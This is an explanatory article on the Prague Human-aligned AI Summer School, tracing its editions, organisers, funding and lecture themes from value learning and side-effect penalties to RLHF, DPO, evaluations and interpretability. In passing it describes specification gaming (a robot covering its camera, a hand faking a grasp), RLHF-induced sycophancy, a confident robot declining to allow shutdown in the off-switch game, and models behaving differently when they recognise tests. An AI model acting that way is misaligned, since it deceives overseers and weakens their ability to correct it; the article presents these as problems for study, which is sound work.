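# The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague: the research themes it announced, 2018 to 2026

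## What the school is and what its announcements contain

The Human-aligned AI Summer School is a short course in Prague on technical AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. The first school took place in 2018, and the organisers scheduled the sixth for July 2026. Before each school, they publish a call for applications that lists the themes of the lectures. These lists show what one group of alignment researchers thought technically trained newcomers should learn, over eight years in which AI systems changed a great deal.

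### Machine learning and the alignment problem

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules the computer follows. In machine learning, the programmer supplies data and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, called parameters, until the program scores well on that measure. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Deep learning means training networks with many such layers. A large network has billions of parameters, all set by training rather than by hand, so its developers cannot tell what it will do in a new situation by reading them, the way they could read the code of a tax calculator.

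A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that followed. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training increases the sum over t of log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}). Filan (2024), in *32*, an episode of his podcast on AI risk research, described the result as mostly a predictor of internet text, with a second, thinner layer above it that pushes the model towards being helpful, truthful and pleasant. Much alignment work on language models concerns how developers add that second layer and how far they can rely on it. By 2026 the school's organisers had given this work a theme of its own.

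Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions more than others. At each step the system observes its situation, acts and receives a numerical reward. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The mathematics takes the reward as given, but in practice somebody has to specify it. If they leave out part of what they wanted, training does not encourage the system to respect that part. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can earn the reward by covering its camera.

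That gap between the reward and what developers wanted is one source of the alignment problem. Another is that developers cannot easily inspect what goals a trained system is pursuing. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, notes that machine-learning systems can behave as though they had goals that people find hard to understand or control. It aims for what it calls intent alignment, which means training models to be helpful and honest instead of manipulative and deceptive. It also expects that scaling up modern techniques far enough would lead to severe misalignment. The case for studying alignment early relies heavily on this forecast.

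The school has come to use the word "alignment" more broadly than this. An assistant that does what its user intends would satisfy the narrow definition, but that definition doesn't specify whose intentions should count when a system affects many people who want different things. Every theme list from 2024 onwards includes this question in some form.

### The organisers and their funding

The names Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak recur. Kulveit trained as a physicist. According to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile on the site of MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, he holds a doctorate from Charles University in Prague and worked on AI alignment and existential risk at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He then co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) at Charles University, where he is principal investigator. Gavenčiak, a computer scientist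 with a background in game theory and machine learning, formed the core of the new group with him.

The school is older than the group. Kulveit lists it among his side projects from the Oxford years on his profile at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Two other organisers, Gajdova and Vojta Kovařík of the Czech Technical University, also signed the 2026 call. For several years Gajdova had announced summer camps on rationality and AI for teenagers, and Kovařík had spoken at the 2025 school.

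ACS studies systems that contain both people and AIs. In its founding announcement, the group argued that researchers usually study one boundary, such as the one between an AI and its developer, in isolation from others, such as those between the developer and the state or between two states. The group put substantial probability on the problems at these boundaries interacting strongly. Its members also wanted a mathematics for the relation between a composite agent, such as a company, and the people who make it up, because game theory mostly describes agents on the same level. These are minority interests within alignment research, but they appear on every theme list from 2024 on, so the lists give them more weight than a survey of the field would.

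The known funding comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on sixteen months of grants, lists $110,000 to Gavenčiak in March 2022 for a third school, lasting four days with 150 participants. This was about three times the fund's average of $37,000 per grantee over the period, when it paid about $12.2 million to 327 grantees. The report includes several pages of reasoning about other grants but only one line about this one, and it does not assess whether the school achieves its aims.

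The 2022 grant comes to about $730 for each planned participant. This is only the fund's share, since other donors or fees may have covered part of the cost. In late June 2025, less than a month before the fifth school opened, the organisers still had places to fill and wrote in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* that they had extra money to support some participants.

### Six editions in nine summers

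No single page lists all the schools, but their numbering can be worked out. An attendee's account, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, describes the "first edition", and a comment beneath it mentions a research camp due in Prague that October. The camp ran from 4 to 14 October 2018, so the first school was also in 2018. The 2022 grant was for the third school, so there must have been a second in between.

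Direct evidence for 2019 comes from Epistea, which ran rationality workshops and with which both Kulveit and Gavenčiak worked. In its notice for a workshop near Prague starting on 28 July 2019, Epistea told readers they could attend both the workshop and "the Human-Aligned AI event", so the school must have fallen just outside that week. The notice shows only that a school was planned, but the later numbering makes sense only if it took place.

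Slightly more of the third school's announcement survives. Another organisation, Privacy Salon, reproduced part of a call in its events calendar, under the title *Human-aligned AI Summer School*. The entry gives no year, but it sits between events on 31 July and 5 August, which is consistent with the third school's opening on 4 August 2022. The calls themselves are available from the fourth school onwards, beginning with *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* in 2024.

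| Edition | Dates | Announcement, or the nearest thing to one | How much of the theme list survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Summer 2018 | *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, an attendee's account | No list; the account covers many of the talks |
| Second | Summer 2019, outside 28 July to 4 August | A mention by Epistea | No list |
| Third | 4–7 August 2022 | Calendar entry by Privacy Salon | Audience and format, but no list |
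| Fourth | 17–20 July 2024 | *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School*, 22 May 2024 | Complete, six topics |
| Fifth | 22–25 July 2025 | *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* | Complete, three areas with several topics each |
| Sixth | 13–16 July 2026 | Call by Gajdova and three colleagues, 20 May 2026 | Complete, five topics |

The school did not run in 2020, 2021 or 2023. The first two of those years fell during the pandemic, when Kulveit worked on epidemic forecasting and advised governments.

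### What a call for applications contains

The calls are short, and the organisers reuse much of the text from year to year. They post each call on the school's site, the EA Forum and LessWrong, a site for discussing rationality and AI. The intended audience hardly changes: doctoral students, people who work in machine learning, "talented students" and anyone else who wants to learn about alignment and has the background to do so. In 2025 the organisers added that they particularly wanted people who were new to alignment but strong in machine learning, mathematics or computer science.

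Every call expects attendees to understand current machine-learning methods and some of the theory behind them. The text that Privacy Salon reproduced also recommends that applicants already know three ideas from alignment. Specification gaming is satisfying the letter of a reward while defeating its purpose, as the cleaning robot does when it covers its camera. Instrumental goals are aims that help with almost any other aim, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network.

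The same call invited researchers from other disciplines, such as evolutionary biology, behavioural economics and statistical mechanics. The choice of examples was probably related to the venue. The school met at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, which also houses ACS and has evolutionary biologists and statistical physicists on its own staff.

The school combines lecture series, smaller workshops, discussions and expert panels, with time for participants to meet each other and sketch projects. The speakers come from companies as well as universities. Those listed in the 2025 call include Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic (who spoke remotely), Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind, and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and Oxford.

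The announcements for the third through sixth schools describe the school, in almost identical words, as focused on teaching and exploring "approaches and frameworks" and less on presenting the latest research results. The 2024 and 2025 calls also promise the latest trends in alignment research, which is in slight tension with that description. The two are compatible if the lectures explain where research is heading rather than present individual papers.

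The preference for frameworks also fits Kulveit's views on research. He told Filan that the chances of aligning AI systems would be better with something like a "physics of intelligent systems" than with a collection of heuristics and empirical experience. He was talking about the science, not teaching, but someone with this view would plausibly build a course around general theories.

### A syllabus and a list of open problems

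In a 2018 comment beneath the attendee's account, someone writing as one of the organisers ("we may try some mixture") contrasted the school with AI Safety Camp, due in Prague that October. The commenter described the school as close to an academic summer school, with talks, coffee breaks, social events and a university behind it, but usually no substantial time for participants' own research. The commenter described the camp as its complement, with plenty of time for research, little structured programme and no talks by senior researchers.

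According to the camp's invitation, participants spent seven weeks preparing online in groups of three to five, then ten days together, aiming to produce a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. The camp's organisers had to choose projects on which a small team could make headway in a few months, while the school's organisers needed topics that a roomful of people could usefully hear about in four days.

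A theme list is a syllabus, and only partly a list of open problems. The 2024 list includes the methods developers already use to align language models, along with their shortcomings. It also includes the unsettled question of what an AI should be aligned to when many people have a stake in the answer. Each is a single entry, and only the wording indicates which is an established technique and which is unsolved.

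An entry in an announcement does not amount to an endorsement of the subject. At the first school, Daniel Filan lectured on inferring human values from behaviour. According to *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, his lecture included reasons not to work on the subject, including that other problems might be more urgent.

A topic's absence from a list is even harder to interpret. It may have been dropped because researchers lost interest in it, because no suitable lecturer was free that July, or because the organisers now expect students to know it already. The lists also track importance only loosely. For example, the organisers recommended interpretability as prior knowledge in the call for the third school, then made it a main topic of the fourth school two years later.

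The lists also show only what the organisers planned, and the lectures may have differed. The 2024 and 2026 calls went out about eight weeks before the school opened. In 2026 the organisers were still confirming speakers when they published the themes, and in 2024 and 2025 they promised to release a detailed programme shortly before the event. For 2018 no advertised list survives, and the evidence is the attendee's account, written from memory, of about 15 hours of talks.

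## The schools of 2018, 2019 and 2022: learning human values and modelling limited agents

The organisers' own list of themes for the first school is lost, but two newsletters described the plans about six weeks before it opened on 2 August 2018. Rohin Shah (2018) wrote in *The Alignment Newsletter #11*, part of his weekly digest of alignment research, that the school would focus on "learning from humans", in particular inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and models of bounded rationality. The EA Newsletter, written for the effective altruism movement, also listed an overview of the latest alignment frameworks.

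Nobody can write down everything people value, but a machine might infer some of it from what people do, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). People forget things and run out of time, so the machine also needs a model of bounded rationality, or how these limits make their choices fall short of what they want.

*Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, the attendee's account, is the main evidence for what the lecturers taught. The attendee warned that it was incomplete and possibly confused, and apologised for leaving out some talks. Filan gave feedback on it, which makes the parts about his own lectures more reliable. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2018), where Filan worked, separately reported what he had taught to about 30 students in Prague. The two reports agree on his main subjects, but only CHAI lists agentmodels.org, an online textbook on modelling agents as computer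 programs.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Filan's subject, inferring values from behaviour, is called value learning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano divides it into narrow and ambitious kinds. Narrow value learning means learning a user's subgoals, such as having the spare room heated before guests arrive. Ambitious value learning means learning what people want in the long term, such as what kind of society they would like to live in.

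Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the standard technique, searches for the reward that best explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for good behaviour given a reward. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward. In IRL the observer knows all of these except the reward. Behaviour alone never determines the reward, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Each method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the possible rewards.

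Bayesian IRL uses probability theory for this. The observer begins with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward R, and after seeing behaviour D updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

The term P(D | R), the probability that someone with reward R would behave in this way, is hard to calculate. The observer has to work out what good behaviour under R looks like, which means solving the whole decision process again for every candidate reward. According to the attendee's account, this makes the method too slow to work in practice.

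Maximum-entropy IRL starts from measurable features of behaviour. For a driver's route these might be its length and the number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the averages seen in the driver's behaviour, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond those averages. It has the form

P(route) ∝ exp(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …)

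where the f's are the features of the route and the θ's are weights, which together serve as the inferred reward. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The attendee gave one reason why this works better in practice: the integrals are easier to approximate efficiently.

Some of Filan's reasons not to work on value learning concerned the inefficiency of the methods at the time, but others were more basic. The true reward may not be among the candidates the designers consider. If they consider only rewards that depend on travel time and fuel, no amount of data will let the method explain why a driver takes a longer route to pass her mother's house. It is also unclear what counts as an action. In a football match, an action could be a movement of the leg, a pass or a change of tactics, and the inferred reward may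 depend on which is chosen.

Probably the most serious objection is that the results depend heavily on the observer's model of human rationality. Gleave (2018) likewise criticised classical methods for making strong assumptions about rationality in *Scaling inverse reinforcement learning for human-compatible AI*, the abstract of a talk given in Cambridge that October. He added that they handle only one agent and do not scale to complicated environments. He and his collaborators were trying to extend IRL to video games and to demonstrations from several people with different preferences.

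An experiment that Shah discussed in his newsletter shows how such assumptions can make a method look better than it is. Kelvin Xu and colleagues wanted to learn rewards from fewer demonstrations by reusing what a system had learned on related tasks. In one test, plain IRL, which did not reuse earlier learning, came second, ahead of two methods that did. Shah guessed that this was because plain IRL assumes that behaviour follows the maximum-entropy distribution, and he believed that the researchers had generated their artificial demonstrations from that same distribution, which real people need not follow.

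### Letting people teach

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them may slow down or exaggerate a movement to make it clearer. Traditional inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats this as ordinary behaviour, so a machine that uses it will infer the wrong goals.

Cooperative IRL models the situation as a game played by a person and an AI system. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to teach, even if that means doing the task less well, and the AI has a reason to learn. A person who always takes the action that is best for the task alone may leave the AI with the wrong idea of the reward.

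These games were hard to solve because the usual approach was to search over rules that specify what the person would do under every reward they might have. With 4 actions and 10 possible rewards there are 4¹⁰ such rules, or about a million, and the solution algorithms take time exponential in that number. Shah reported that Dhruv Malik, Malayandi Palaniappan and colleagues had found a shortcut that relies on the person in the game having perfect information. It let them solve a game with around 10 billion states and replace the perfectly rational person with one who makes mistakes. In some solutions the person waited instead of making progress on the task, because waiting was a good signal of what they wanted. The researchers had tested the approach on real people only in a very preliminary pilot.

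The off-switch game applies similar reasoning to shutdown. A robot has a plan but is unsure whether the person would like it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person stops the plan if it is bad and allows it otherwise, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off, even without a special rule requiring this.

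This result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 7 − 13ε, which is better than acting unless the person is wrong more than 46% of the time. But if the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5ε, so an error rate of 10% is enough to make the robot act without asking. A confident robot that thinks people are unreliable has little reason to accept shutdown, even if it cares only about what they want.

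In inverse reward design, the AI treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. For example, the designer of a delivery robot might reward short trips while thinking only of streets and pavements. If the robot comes to a frozen pond, the written reward favours crossing it, but that reward is poor evidence of what the designer would want there, because the designer never considered ponds. A risk-averse robot that takes this uncertainty into account will go round. The same caution would keep it away from new things that are safe, so the method gives up some usefulness for protection against gaps in the reward.

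### Bounded rationality

*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* defines bounded rationality as the idea that people can be only as rational as their information, cognitive abilities and time allow. At the school, Daniel Braun presented a mathematical version he had developed with Pedro Ortega. It treats deciding as a search that uses up resources, and measures the resources used in units of information.

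Someone who starts with eight equally good candidates and settles on one has halved the field three times, which costs three bits. More generally, let p₀ be the probabilities with which a person would choose if they did not think at all, and p the probabilities after some thought. The cost of thinking is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p₀(x)]

which is zero if thinking changes nothing and grows as p moves away from p₀. The person then chooses p to maximize

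E[U] − KL(p‖p₀)/β

where E[U] is the expected utility of the choice and β sets how cheap thinking is. To find the best p, set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. This gives log[p(x)/p₀(x)] = βU(x) + a constant, and therefore

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(βU(x))

Suppose a person is choosing between two options with utilities 1 and 0, and without thinking would pick either with equal probability. As β approaches 0, thinking takes too much effort to be worthwhile, and the person's chance of picking the better option approaches 50%. At β = 1 they pick it about 73% of the time, using 0.16 bits of information. At β = 5 they pick it about 99% of the time, using 0.94 bits. Always picking the better option would take 1 bit, and is optimal only in the limit where thinking takes no effort. A person who sometimes picks the worse option can therefore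 be making the best use of limited resources.

The formula also shows why value learning depends so much on the model of the person. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that someone prefers tea to coffee by one unit of utility, or coffee to tea by the same amount, and then sees them choose tea once. The probability that the person prefers tea rises to 73% if the observer assumes β = 1, and to 99% if the observer assumes that people choose more carefully, with β = 5.

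Habits can reverse the conclusion. If the person prefers tea but would choose it only 10% of the time from habit alone, then at β = 1 they choose tea about 23% of the time. An observer who ignored the habit would see them choose mostly coffee and conclude that the person prefers coffee.

Filan's lecture on planning was about a different departure from the ideal. People tend to plan in chunks: they decide to go to the airport and only later think about which door to leave by. Reinforcement learning has a version of this in which the agent chooses among "options", routines that last for several steps. If an option lasts k steps, the value of starting it is the expected sum

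r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

where V(sₖ) is the value of the state in which it ends. This has the same structure as the Bellman equation for single actions, which defines the value of a state by the reward available now and the value of the state that follows. Researchers can therefore keep using the standard methods.

An observer can misread people's preferences by assuming that they choose every step separately. A common assumption in IRL is that people are "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value). Someone driving to a shop near their office on a Saturday may follow their usual route to work and pass a shortcut. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, that would count as evidence that they prefer the longer road. The attendee's account cites a 2018 paper by Cundy and Filan for the claim that human planning does not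 fit this model.

### Agent foundations

Abram Demski's two talks were further from any practical method. They covered agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be a rational agent. The attendee reported being among several listeners who were confused at the end of the first talk by a "magic correlation" between probabilities and expected utility, so the record is weakest here.

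The talk compared two sets of axioms for decision theory. In Leonard Savage's version, an agent assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes, and its preferences determine a unique set of probabilities. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version treats an action as a proposition that may be true or false, and every proposition has both a probability and an expected utility. In this version, the agent's preferences do not always determine its probabilities.

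For example, one agent thinks a good and a bad outcome are equally likely and gives them utilities of +1 and −1. Multiplying each probability by 1 + V/2, where V is the utility, and dividing each utility by the same factor produces an agent who gives the good outcome a probability of 75% and assigns utilities of +2/3 and −2. This method works for any number of outcomes if the average utility is zero and every factor is positive, and it never changes how the agent ranks propositions. It raises the probability of whatever the agent likes, which may be the correlation that puzzled the audience.

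The attendee took this as a challenge to agent designs that rely on Bayesian updating. It also complicates value learning, because if Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms are the right ones, someone who knew all of a person's preferences still could not be sure which part reflected beliefs and which reflected values.

Demski's second talk was about embedded agents. Most theory places the agent outside its environment, like a chess player looking down at the board. An actual AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world, and the world is far too large for the system to model in full. Naturalized induction is the problem of how such an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it. One of Filan's reasons for not working on value learning was that problems of this kind might be more urgent.

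### Side effects and the vase

Victoria Krakovna's lecture was about the unintended damage an AI system can cause even when it is pursuing the right goal. A robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way because nobody told it to avoid the vase. Designers cannot list everything that should stay intact, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on unnecessary disruption.

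Such a penalty needs a definition of change and a way to separate what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway. It also has to allow for the consequences of success. A cure for cancer would raise life expectancy, and a system that treated this as a side effect would have a reason to undo it. According to the attendee's record, Krakovna's criteria were that the penalty should apply to unnecessary actions, effects the agent itself caused, and irreversible changes.

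A simple approach is to compare the world with an "inaction baseline", the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. This works for the robot carrying the box, because the vase would be intact without the robot, so breaking it earns a penalty. But suppose the vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the robot's task is to take it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so once the robot has rescued it and collected the reward, the world differs from the baseline. The robot can remove that difference by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it smash.

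Relative reachability compares what is still possible instead of what is the case. For each state the world could be in, it measures how easily the agent can reach that state from the present one and from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss:

(1/N) Σ max(R(baseline → s) − R(now → s), 0)

where the sum runs over all N possible states s, and R measures reachability from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two states, vase intact and vase broken. From "intact" both are reachable, since anyone can break a vase. From "broken", only "broken" is.

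| Situation | Baseline | Now | Penalty for any difference from the baseline | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot knocks over a vase | Intact | Broken | 1 | 1/2 |
| Robot rescues a vase from the belt | Broken | Intact | 1 | 0 |

After the rescue, the robot can reach everything it could have reached from the baseline, and more. It incurs no penalty, so it gains nothing by smashing the vase. The attendee reported that this method led to safe behaviour in two small simulated worlds, one with a conveyor belt and one based on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

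Krakovna left two questions open. One is how to compute the baseline. A program can rerun a simulation with the agent removed, but in a real household somebody has to predict what would have happened without the agent. The other is how well the method could work for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The formula sums over every possible state, which is easy for two states but infeasible for the actual world without some approximation.

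A few weeks before the school, Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, had proposed a different solution, which Shah summarised. Turner's system keeps a list of permitted changes, such as turning a carrot into carrot slices, and penalises all others. An omission from the list makes the system less useful but does no damage. Shah liked this feature, but he doubted that the system could extend its list sensibly to new cases. An AI controlling traffic lights might need permission to turn a red light green without taking this as permission to turn a green light red. Relative reachability needs no list, but it cannot distinguish irreversible changes that people would welcome from those they would regret.

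### What survives from 2019 and 2022

No announcement or programme for the 2019 school has come to light, so its themes are unknown.

The 2022 school is slightly better documented. *prg.ai newsletter #25*, published that June by an organisation that promotes AI in Prague, describes it in nearly the same words as Privacy Salon's undated calendar entry, *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, including the invitation to other disciplines. The calendar entry is therefore almost certainly from 2022. Neither source names a lecture or a speaker.

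The recommended background gives some idea of the level. Two of its three ideas, specification gaming and instrumental goals, overlap with the 2018 lectures. Inverse reward design responds to the faulty rewards that make specification gaming possible, and the off-switch game concerns avoiding shutdown, a typical instrumental goal. By 2022 the organisers could recommend that students read about these problems in advance, though they may well have lectured on them too.

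They did not explain their choice of outside disciplines, but each is connected to alignment. Evolutionary biologists study how a process that selects only for reproduction produced animals with aims of their own, which resembles the worry that training may produce systems with goals their developers did not choose. Behavioural economists measure how people's choices depart from the rational ideal, which is information IRL needs. In statistical mechanics, the probability that a physical system is in a state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Braun and Ortega's formula is the same equation with utility in place of negative energy and β in place of 1/kT, so a physicist would already know much of the mathematics of a decision-maker with limited resources.

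## The 2024 list: language models, measurement, theory and many-agent settings

Between the third school, in August 2022, and the fourth, in July 2024, chatbots built on large language models became everyday products. Companies trained them partly on people's judgements, so learning what people want, the main subject of the first school, had become a routine part of building them. The organisers' call of 22 May 2024 listed six topics, including one devoted to language models.

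There is only weak evidence of how closely the talks followed this list. In *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025*, the organisers used the previous school's programme to illustrate content and structure. This suggests they were satisfied with it, but they had written almost the same sentence the year before.

### An overview of the problem

The first topic was an overview of the alignment problem and current approaches to it. Introductory courses often divide the problem into outer and inner alignment, as does *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of MIT AI Alignment's eight-week reading group. Outer alignment concerns whether the goal developers specify is the one they want, which was the problem with the cleaning robot. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues the specified goal.

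Suppose developers train a delivery robot in a town where every customer happens to have a red door. A robot that has learned to find the right address and one that has learned to find red doors earn the same reward. The developers discover which one they have when it has to deliver to a customer with a blue door.

The 2026 curriculum also includes threat models, AI policy and evidence for misalignment. An overview can now draw on observed behaviour as well as forecasts.

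### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The second topic was the alignment of large language models, under the heading "RLHF, DPO and beyond". The organisers promised to cover the methods' shortcomings too. A model trained only to predict internet text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) corrects this by training the model on a reward learned from people's preferences between outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

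The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced a starting model. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

Next, the researchers trained a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts these numbers to fit the labelers' choices, on the assumption that

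P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If A scores one unit higher than B, the reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer A 73% of the time. This is the "Boltzmann-rational" assumption from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to people choosing between two texts.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

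E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what the labelers compared, and without the penalty, training can push the language model towards strange answers that score well and that people would dislike.

This objective has the same form as the one Daniel Braun presented at the first school for a person with limited resources. The starting model takes the place of the person's habits, and the solution has the same form too:

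π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The only difference is that β now sits in the denominator, so a large β keeps the model close to where it started.

The labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Because the main measure of success was approval from the same people the models had been trained to please, Ouyang and colleagues also asked labelers who had produced no training data, and their preferences were similar.

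### Where human feedback falls short

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separated problems that better practice could solve from those that need a different method or additional safeguards. The first group includes labelers who are careless or cannot see enough. In one experiment they cite, people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping it.

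The more basic difficulty is that people cannot reliably judge work that is hard to check. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. RLHF rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so a model can earn reward by sounding confident when it is wrong or by agreeing with the evaluator (sycophancy). Casper and colleagues were unsure how much of the sycophancy in current models comes from RLHF, since models show some of it before this training begins.

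Reward models add their own errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they often learn things that merely correlate with approval. If labelers like accurate answers and the accurate answers in the data happen to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length. The survey also covers methods that replace the human judge with another AI system. These methods save labour, but developers then have to ask whether the AI judge's standards are good.

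### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires developers to train a separate reward model and then run reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both. They started from the solution above and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating it takes a great deal of computing power because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the chance that a labeler prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels, and developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

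Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes the loss

−log σ(β[log-ratio of preferred answer − log-ratio of rejected answer])

where an answer's log-ratio is log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which measures how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the starting model, also called the reference model. At the beginning of training both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose that later the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1. With β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 3) = −log 0.574, or about 0.554.

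The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 would also give 0.554, although the preferred answer would then be only about a third as likely as before. DPO trains a model to rank two answers correctly, which does not guarantee that it will produce the better one more often.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the usual form of RLHF, and was at least as good at summarization and single replies in dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews later work and credits the method with simpler and more stable training. However, DPO does not improve the human judgements it learns from, so if labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the model will learn the wrong answer.

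The organisers did not specify in 2024 what they meant by "beyond" RLHF and DPO. In *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* they named several newer training methods and did not mention either of these two.

### Measuring behaviour

The third topic was how to understand and oversee AI systems "on the behavioral level". A behavioural evaluation gives a system tasks or situations and records what it does. It can show that a system is able to write a working computer virus, or that it sometimes deceives users. It is much harder to show that a system will never do these things. For example, a model that misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests, but would misbehave about 1,000 times in a million conversations.

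Developers nevertheless use evaluations in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many safety cases. One is that a model that does not show a dangerous ability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see warning signs before a model gains the ability.

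The InstructGPT experiments illustrate a weakness in the first premise. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. GPT-3 was the same model in both comparisons, so part of the original gap came from how it was prompted. An evaluator who finds no dangerous ability may not have found the right prompt.

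Evaluation awareness is a more recent difficulty. Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and if a model behaves differently when it does, the results are misleading however many tests are run. The estimate above assumes that the tests are a fair sample of ordinary use, which they would not be in that case. More realistic tests would help, but evaluators would still need a way to know whether a model had recognised them as tests.

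### Looking inside the model

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to know whether InstructGPT was honest, which depends on whether its output matches its beliefs. They could not find out what it believed, so they measured whether its statements were true. Interpretability, the fourth topic, could in principle show what a model believes. The organisers summarised the topic with the question "What's going on inside of the models?"

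Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from 2024, the researcher Neel Nanda described taking apart a small network that did clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. He had trained it only to predict well, but it had learned an algorithm based on trigonometry. The algorithm in effect treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, which add up to 420°, the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. Testing the network's answers could not have shown that it used this method.

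Nanda's main reason for applying this to alignment was that an aligned model and a model that tells people what they want to hear may give the same answers. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast makes the same point when introducing *Embryology of AI*, an episode with the researchers Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet. The host credits interpretability with great progress in identifying the concepts inside networks, but thinks there is still no reliable way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

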